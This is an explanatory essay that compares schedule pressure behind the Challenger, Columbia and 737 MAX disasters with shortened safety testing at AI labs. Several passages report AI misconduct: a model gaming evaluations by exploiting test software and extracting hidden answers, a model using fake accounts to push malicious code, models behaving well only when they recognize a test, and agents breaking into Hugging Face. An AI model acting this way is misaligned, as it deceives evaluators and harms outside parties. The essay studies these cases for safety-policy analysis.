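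NASA's booster managers at Kennedy and at Marshall Space Flight Center disputed this advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F, so cold might not be the cause. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly, asked to quantify his concern, said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back into shape. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. Mulloy later said he didn't believe anyone at Thiokol in Utah had heard the remark about April.

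Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot to argue against launching. Boisjoly told the Commission that they stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

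The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it.

How much the schedule contributed that night is less clear. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. But Boisjoly felt that the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. A contractor may want to please its customer even without schedule pressure, but NASA was trying to fly 15 missions in a year.

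### How the burden of proof shifted

Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he and his colleagues could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He recognized the reversal only several days later, while Boisjoly said he had felt it during the call.

The evidence about cold O-rings was inconclusive, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Doubt would usually have been a reason to wait, but reversing the burden made it a reason to launch. The engineers could not have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

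The missing data also counted against the person who had spent months asking for them. If an organization is too busy to run a test and then demands results from anyone who objects, its haste makes it harder for them to argue for waiting. An AI evaluator who suspects that a model has a dangerous ability but has not had time to build a test for it would be in a similar position.

The Commission's own finding about the burden of proof concerned ice on the launch pad, which did not cause the accident. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the shuttle's winged crew vehicle), told NASA that it could not assure that flying was safe. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also wrote that NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe, "rather than proving it was safe". Rockwell dealt with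 different NASA managers, so this reversal of the burden of proof was probably not limited to one tense phone call.

NASA's reviews formally required contractors to certify that their equipment was ready. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the people involved reversed this burden of proof and expected worried engineers to show that launching was unsafe. An AI lab's safety framework might likewise require evidence that a model is safe, while people in the last meeting before launch ask a worried tester to prove that it is dangerous.

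### Misconduct or routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a terrible mistake, not misconduct. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find managers who knowingly gambled with lives. The original records convinced her that the Commission had misunderstood NASA staff's language and therefore how they made decisions. For example, the Commission criticized Mulloy's six consecutive waivers of a launch constraint that NASA had imposed because of O-ring damage. Vaughan found that such waivers complied with NASA's rules, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, though a waiver that follows the rules can still be unsafe.

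Vaughan found what she called the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept departures from the design as normal. Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode. When damage first appeared, engineers treated it as a possible danger, studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan told Astronomy that this went on until "accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

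The Commission gave a fairly similar history of the joint. It wrote that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. The accounts differ more about the night before the launch. If NASA always expected engineers to support a recommendation with figures, its demands on Boisjoly were routine. But Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the discussion that night reversed the usual practice, and an account based on routine does not explain that reversal well.

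The schedule could have mattered in either account. It may have pushed managers towards launching that night, or it may have affected decisions over several years by making it easier to accept a little more erosion than to ground the fleet and redesign the joint. The slower process would be harder for an AI lab to detect, because it can happen without anyone feeling rushed or breaking a rule. For example, a lab might release a model despite an ambiguous test result, and nothing bad happens. If the next model's result is slightly worse, the team may compare it with the last one and release the new model too.

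### Columbia and the February 2004 date

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA had reformed its safety reviews after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes foam loss as another known defect that managers had come to accept.

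The Board's investigators repeatedly heard about February 19, 2004, the date NASA planned to launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it if the launch slipped. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In the shuttle and station managers' monthly briefings to NASA's head, more than half of the slides typically concerned the time left in the schedule.

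By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it in 2001. Technical problems and other delays then used up the spare time, but the date stayed fixed. To make up time, managers cut some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned work over the winter holidays. By December 2002 they expected to miss the date by one or two months but kept it as the target. Several senior NASA managers denied that there was undue pressure. Many employees disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the employees.

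NASA's original design rules said that the shuttle's external tank must not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and people had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam fell from the tank's left bipod ramp and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, due after the next launch, and later postponed the due date until after Columbia's mission.

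This was the first time NASA had noticed foam missing from the bipod ramp and not classified the loss as an anomaly. If the next flight had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The Board concluded that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision.

This inference is reasonable, but the foam problem was much older than the Node 2 date. NASA had already launched with an unresolved foam anomaly in 1992. Managers might have downgraded the October strike even with months to spare, because their main argument was that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. The timing makes it more likely that the schedule had an effect, but this was only one decision.

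### Engineers' requests for images of the wing

Photo analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch, but no camera had caught a clear view of the impact. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request military images, for pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it. Four days later Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked another NASA official what it would take to get images, because his engineers were concerned. The Board counted three requests in all. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, also e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Shuttle managers declined to seek images or have the crew look.

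The engineers needed the images because their other evidence was poor. Their computer model, Crater, had been checked only against debris of up to three cubic inches, and they estimated this piece was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater usually overestimated damage, but they could not judge the danger well without knowing exactly where the foam had hit. Like Thiokol's engineers, they could not prove their concern, and this time managers controlled the best way to check it.

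The managers did not rush the analysis. One official wrote in a log that there was "no rush on this issue", and managers said the work could wait until after the holiday weekend, though Boeing's engineers worked that weekend anyway. NASA's rules required the mission management team to meet every day, but it met five times during the flight. Its chair, Linda Ham, said at one meeting that they could do little about damage during the mission. She was more interested in the reasons NASA had given earlier for flying with foam loss, and she privately called those reasons "lousy". If they were unsound, NASA would have to delay the next flight, for which she was also a senior launch manager.

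The Board concluded that the program's managers were mostly concerned about the schedule, not about Columbia. Pressure to launch the next mission seems to have shifted their attention away from the current one. They still had time to examine Columbia, since getting pictures of the shuttle would have taken little effort compared with the stakes. A hurried AI lab could likewise respond slowly to a problem in a model it has already released because its managers are thinking about the next one.

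Ham's belief that nothing could be done is another explanation, and it doesn't depend on schedule pressure, since people have less reason to look for damage they think they can't repair. The Board later described a rescue or repair that might have saved Columbia's crew. When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control asked its crew to inspect the shuttle on the second day of the flight. But Atlantis had a robotic arm with a camera, while Columbia's crew would have needed a spacewalk to see the front edge of the wing near the body.

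### Cost, schedule and staff pressure at Boeing

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a false sensor reading. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) wrote a report on the aircraft after an 18-month investigation.

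The House committee listed production pressure as one of five main themes. The others, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), were faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and faced what the committee called "tremendous financial pressure", according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. This pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee also found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Because these problems occurred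 together, nobody can say how many of the deaths a slower schedule would have prevented.

Cost and speed can be hard to separate, as one of Boeing's decisions shows. Boeing asked the FAA at least twice to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals and training, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight, according to a letter from the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen. On both fatal flights, MCAS activated within the normal range. Leaving a feature out of training could save airlines money and help Boeing avoid delay. Boeing's requests could also reflect an honest but mistaken belief about when the software would operate.

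The letter also reports a November 2016 Boeing survey of employees who certify parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they answer to the FAA for their certification decisions. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing carried out the survey almost two years before the first crash, so knowledge of the crashes could not have influenced the answers. This is an advantage over most evidence in accident reports. But "undue pressure" may cover more than deadlines, and staff who felt pressured may have been more or less likely to respond than others. The published figures also don't show how many of the 29% had experienced pressure themselves.

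These employees are one of the closest counterparts to an AI lab's safety staff, who also judge a product for the company that wants to release it. Although they could turn to a regulator, more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure. An official reporting channel may therefore not be enough for a lab that relies on its evaluators to speak up.

DeFazio and Larsen also mention a supervisor on the 737 MAX assembly line who warned senior managers about schedule pressure in June 2018, four months before the first crash. The warning concerned factory work, while the committee traced the crashes largely to design and certification. The warning is evidence that people at Boeing felt hurried, but the supervisor did not predict the failure of MCAS.

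### Rasmussen's model of drift toward the limit of safety

NASA's managers gradually accepted more risk, without anyone deciding to run an unsafe program. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposes a general explanation for this kind of change.

Rasmussen imagined an organization's way of working as a point inside three limits. Beyond the first, work is too expensive and the organization goes out of business. Beyond the second, work is too laborious for people to keep up. Beyond the third, work is unsafe and accidents happen. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favor variations that cost less, and workers favor those that take less effort, so the point tends to move away from the first two limits and, unless something pushes back, toward the third. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces the diagram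 in which Rasmussen predicted that, under strong pressure, behavior "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

People notice rising costs and long hours immediately, but they may not know where the limit of safety is until they cross it. Several layers of checks can make that limit even harder to see. If a tester skips one check and a colleague's check catches the problem, nothing bad happens, and the tester has some reason to skip it again. When several people have skipped checks this way, an ordinary mistake that used to be harmless can cause an accident. Investigators may then blame the person who made the mistake, even though the checks that others skipped could have caught it.

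A hypothetical AI lab allows ten days to evaluate a model and cuts the time by 5% with each release because the previous evaluation went well. No single cut exceeds half a day, but after 14 releases the testers have only 4.9 days. A manager who compares each schedule with the last one sees only small savings. Vaughan described the same mistake with the O-rings, and the normalization of deviance explains why nobody notices how much time has been lost. Rasmussen's model explains what causes the cuts.

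Rasmussen's model does not predict how fast an organization will drift or how close it is to an accident, and people can make it fit almost any accident afterwards. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the idea is coherent but not that real organizations behave this way. The model fits the shuttle cases quite well, since NASA had years to get used to O-ring and foam damage. It fits the 737 MAX less well, because MCAS was based on mistaken assumptions from the start.

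### Hindsight and the projects that ended well

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important warning easy to pick out. The Columbia Board called earlier debris strikes a "strong signal", but acknowledged that it was judging in retrospect. Ham's team first discussed the strike at a meeting where it had already dealt with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a communications problem. Judging whether managers should have recognized the warning would also require knowing how many equally worrying reports had turned out to be harmless.

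For a similar reason, broken rules are poor evidence. Rasmussen argued that workers never follow rules to the letter, according to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. An investigator can therefore usually find a violation after an accident, even if people had done the same thing safely for years.

Witnesses have hindsight too, and often a reputation to protect. Challenger's launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. He may have been right, but he said this after seven people had died. Documents written before an accident, such as NASA's December 2002 schedule slides and Boeing's 2016 survey, are more trustworthy in this respect, although investigators still choose which ones to publish.

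Accident reports alone can't be used to estimate how much schedule pressure adds to risk, because they leave out hurried projects that ended well. Of the first 113 shuttle missions, 111 brought their crews home, and many of those also flew on a tight schedule with known defects. If four in five large engineering projects ran under heavy schedule pressure, and the pressure had no effect on safety, investigators of three randomly chosen accidents would still find it in all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX are not a random sample, because people who write about haste choose them for the pressure their investigators found. Estimating the added risk would require equally detailed records of hurried projects that succeeded and unhurried ones that failed, but governments rarely investigate successful launches.

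## Testing time and the rigour of evaluations at AI labs

The public record of testing at AI labs is much thinner than the shuttle investigators' files. It consists mostly of news reports quoting unnamed testers, the labs' own system cards, and reports by outside evaluators, who often need the lab's approval before they publish. These sources are fairly good evidence that some testers have had very little time with a model. They are less useful for judging how much this matters, because the tests have other weaknesses that a later launch would not fix.

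### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had undergone six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

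The two figures may measure different things. Six months seems to be the whole period in which anyone tested GPT-4, whereas the days for o3 are how long some individual testers had. The drop in testing time is probably smaller than the comparison suggests, but the account comes from eight sources, so it can't be dismissed as one employee's complaint.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Pointing to automation is a reasonable reply to a complaint about the number of days spent testing, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight.

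OpenAI also faced a complaint that it had left some tests out. To learn what a determined attacker could get from a model, testers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialized material such as virology data. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The company said that it followed best practices and documented its methods openly, and no common standard required fine-tuning.

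A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that the company kept developing. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint lets testers start earlier, which partly makes up for a short testing period, but they may never examine the last changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had little time to test o3. More than a year later, the week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Axios did not say how many testers were affected, and testers who have enough time have less reason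 to talk to a reporter.

Disclosures of exact testing periods are rarer. Anthropic disclosed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had one week to try to get dangerous biological help from Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on October 26, 2026. It delivered its first findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had 18 days in all, but only a week with the versions OpenAI was proposing to launch.

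SecureBio found a problem in the first four days of testing. One test involves asking a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate blocking software switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault mattered mainly for people who could get around the blocking software or had special permission to use the model without it.

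SecureBio already had this test and knew how earlier models had done on it, so the change was easy to see. It would have needed much longer to find a danger it had no test for.

These testing windows have not shrunk steadily. SecureBio had 18 days in late 2026, more than some o3 testers had in 2025. The windows are also a poor guide to a lab's own testing, which can start much earlier. A lab can therefore run more tests than ever while giving some testers less time. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.6 at several points during its training and called the safety evaluation its most comprehensive so far.

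### What a shorter window might miss

A simple model gives some idea of what is at stake when a window shrinks. Suppose an AI system has a hidden hazard that testers would take T weeks to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it in any week of searching. The chance that they find it within t weeks is then:

chance of finding the hazard = 1 − exp(−t/T)

If a hazard takes eight weeks to find on average, and the rate of discovery is constant, testers have a 96% chance of finding it within 26 weeks and a 12% chance within one. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the average falls to 0.8 weeks and the chance of finding the hazard within one week rises to 71%. So even if OpenAI's reply about automation is largely right, a one-week window could still miss far more than a six-month one. Automation would have to make the search 26 times faster for one week of testing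 to match 26.

| Average time to find the hazard by hand | 1 week by hand | 3 weeks by hand | 26 weeks by hand | 1 week at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 63% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8 weeks | 12% | 31% | 96% | 71% |
| 52 weeks | 2% | 6% | 39% | 17% |

The length of the testing window matters most for hazards that are moderately hard to find. A short window does little harm when a hazard is easy to find, and testers will probably miss a very hard one even if they have six months.

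The eight weeks and the tenfold speed-up are invented, and several assumptions could be wrong. The formula assumes a constant chance of success, but testers usually need time to set up. If they spend two days of a five-day week getting their software to work, their chance of finding the eight-week hazard falls from 12% to 7%. Losing the same two days from a 26-week window makes almost no difference. But testers may also try their most promising ideas early, which would make the first week more productive than the formula assumes.

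The formula also assumes that automation speeds up every search equally. Suppose it works that well for half of the eight-week hazards but doesn't help with the rest, which only a curious person would notice. One week of testing would then find an average of 42% of all eight-week hazards, instead of 71%. Software can quickly repeat a known list of dangerous questions, but it may help less with dangers nobody has thought of. AI systems that devise their own tests could narrow this gap.

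Finally, the formula assumes that testers recognize the hazard when they see it, that the number of testers stays the same, and that the model doesn't change while they search. Users may still find a missed hazard within weeks of release, but by then people can exploit it.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to fix

Time pressure can also affect the quality of the tests. Anthropic raised this possibility when it disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model.

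Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous aims, but this reassurance addressed only the risk of deliberate sabotage. A model without such aims can still write a faulty repair, and a hurried engineer can accept it. Anthropic's warning about teams accepting code they don't fully understand applies equally to honest mistakes, which evidence of a model's good behaviour doesn't rule out.

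Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described some faults in its tests of whether the model could do AI research. It tried a new method in which Claude compared several models' results, and found grading failures, wrongly formatted answers and other problems that could have affected scores. Anthropic did not say that haste or AI-written code had caused them. It believed they did not change the overall picture, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Reporting the highest score protects against a fault that spoils some of the runs, but it would not help if the grading software marked the same correct answer wrong every time.

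The comparison also showed Opus 4.6 breaking the rules of one task. Staff had found the same behavior in the previous model by reading the records themselves. AI help can evidently improve the checking of tests as well as weaken it, and the risk depends on whether a person has time to understand what the AI did. The freelance developers who had one hour instead of four used AI output with little or no change about twice as often, which suggests that people cut back on understanding the AI's work when time is short.

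Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and working on remedies, and it has continued to use AI in safety work. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. An extra reviewer does no harm if people still do their own reading, but when they are short of time they may be tempted to rely on the reviewer instead.

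### A survey of 16 employees

To test whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic gave it tasks much easier than the job. A model that failed them could not do the job, but a pass was inconclusive, because a few hours of successful work don't show that a model can manage a project for weeks. Evaluators call such tests "saturated" when models pass nearly all of them.

Anthropic had some warning that this would happen. It had decided that any score above 0.6 on one set of research tasks would call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 when Anthropic released it, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 about ten weeks later. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it might build tests with longer tasks or have to depend more on expert judgment. Ten weeks is not long to design realistic projects that take a person weeks and to have people complete them for comparison. The interval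 between releases may have mattered more here than the deadline for testing any one model.

With the tests saturated, Anthropic based its conclusion that the model could not replace a junior researcher mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to be able to do so within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

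METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with using this survey to show that the risk was very low. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR's earlier experiments with software developers also gave it reason to doubt that people can judge well how much AI affects their own work.

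The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected any misreading of the question by the other eleven. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so METR considered it inaccurate to say that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

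METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The decision looks correct in retrospect, but the published case for it was too weak at the time.

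METR did not blame haste for any of this. Several of the faults would have taken almost no time to avoid, since adding a "less than 1%" option to a questionnaire takes a minute. A larger sample would have taken longer, but probably only days. Hurried people may write questionnaires less carefully, but so may people who already expect a particular answer, and it's impossible to tell from the survey which happened.

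The pace of releases had a clearer effect on the review. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and a few days later published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. METR (2026) published a review of that report on March 12. The review covering the staff survey began on March 6, and METR (2026) published it on May 8, three months after the launch. Nobody seems to have rushed the reviewers, but by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review's conclusions did not apply. If careful outside review takes nine weeks and a lab releases models more often than that, the lab will tend to reuse flawed methods before it learns about the flaws.

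### Less time for the people taking part in a trial

A testing window is usually the time evaluators have with a model. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, the people using the model also had different amounts of time, which may have made Opus 4.6 look less dangerous than it was.

With help from a Claude model, experts with doctorates tried to write a complete laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Whatever the model, people with more time should produce better procedures.

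| Model | Time participants had | Average score | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results follow the number of days exactly. Opus 4 is also the oldest of the three, so its low score is unsurprising. Opus 4.6 seemed to help experts less than Opus 4.5, which is odd because Opus 4.6 did better on a range of other biology tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that the difference in time might explain some of this, but did not say why the trials had different lengths.

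The extra day probably did not change the decision. Anthropic would have stopped treating the trial as reassuring only if the average had fallen below 1.8 critical failures, and it was 6.6. Anthropic had loosened this limit from 4.5 after consulting experts, but 6.6 would have passed under the old limit too. As models get closer to the limit, however, a shorter trial could produce a reassuring result that a longer one would not, so cutting time from an evaluation of dangerous abilities can bias the result towards allowing a launch.

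### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report covered several models in 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that the company's best task-based research tests had saturated. Anthropic had described the same problem with Opus 4.6 six months earlier. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

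In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

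These main criticisms concern methods and monitoring, not a shortage of time. Haste could still be an indirect cause. In a capability trap, years of putting off improvements can leave a lab with weak methods even if nobody rushes a particular evaluation. But detecting hidden aims in an AI model is an unsolved scientific problem, so even a lab with no competitors might have produced a report with the same gaps.

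Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

A safety case that rests mostly on what models can't yet do has to be renewed as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, an assessment would go out of date in roughly half the time, even if testers had as many weeks as before to complete it.

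METR had much more access for this work than for the October review. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by that date. METR published this view on November 5, just over 16 weeks later, which is late given that the threshold is meant to provide advance notice.

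Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential information could speed up other developers. Competition can therefore make a lab's safety claims harder to check even when it doesn't shorten the time available for testing. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. More time or better evidence might reduce that uncertainty.

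Short testing windows are a poor explanation for faults that last many months. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, in the area of chemical and biological weapons. The company had plenty of time to find the gap, but its staff may have been too busy with new models to recheck old safeguards, or may have had no reason to suspect a fault.

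### Costly tests, limited access and models that recognize tests

When an evaluator says that a model was hard to test in the time available, time may be only part of the problem, because some tests have become too expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, using serious software flaws that nobody had made public. He would have had to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, and more time would not have lowered the price. One frontier lab told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean searching software that other people depend on.

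Limited access is harder to separate from lack of time. If usage limits halve the speed at which testers can query a model, a two-week window is equivalent to one week at full speed in the discovery model. Testers will correctly report that they ran out of time, but the lab could fix the problem by raising the limit, without delaying the launch.

Better access does not guarantee a useful result, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, but the model often cheated. For example, it exploited faults in the testing software to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and its estimate of the model's ability to do software tasks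 depended heavily on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. More time would have let evaluators read more records and repair some faults, but they would still have had to decide how to score correct answers obtained by cheating.

Models that recognize a test are harder to evaluate, because they may behave well only when they think they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, during an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explained this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

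The discovery model can include this problem. If there is a 50% chance that an AI model hides its bad behavior in every test the evaluators know how to run, their chance of finding the eight-week hazard in 26 weeks falls from 96% to 48%. More testing of the same kind can't raise that chance above 50%. To exceed that limit, the evaluators would have to use their time to invent a test that the AI model doesn't recognize.

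Labs give outside evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests to this dependence. It explains why an outside group might accept four days without complaint, but not why OpenAI's own staff also had only days in 2025, according to the Financial Times.

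## How AI labs have responded to staff warnings under release pressure

OpenAI's safety staff complained about rushed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, which the company reportedly squeezed into one week in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed up a new testing procedure so that OpenAI could keep its launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as saying, "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, so they could guess what result the managers expected.

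### Two employees' warning about monitoring

Two years later, OpenAI's executives received a similar complaint by email. The New York Times reported it on September 29, 2026, in *OpenAI Ignored Employees' Warnings About Safely Testing A.I. Models*, and 凤凰网 published a Chinese-language summary, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). According to the summary, two employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and so could not judge how advanced they were or make sure they were safe. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. A few months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

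This is probably the clearest public example of a lab citing a deadline in response to a safety concern. The Times had seen the emails, which the employees wrote before the breach, so hindsight could not have shaped their warning. Only the employees claim that nothing changed afterwards, and the executives may have had reasons they did not give. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company had internal channels for reporting security problems, took every report seriously and recognized it needed to improve its practices faster. He did not deny the exchange, at least in this summary of his reply.

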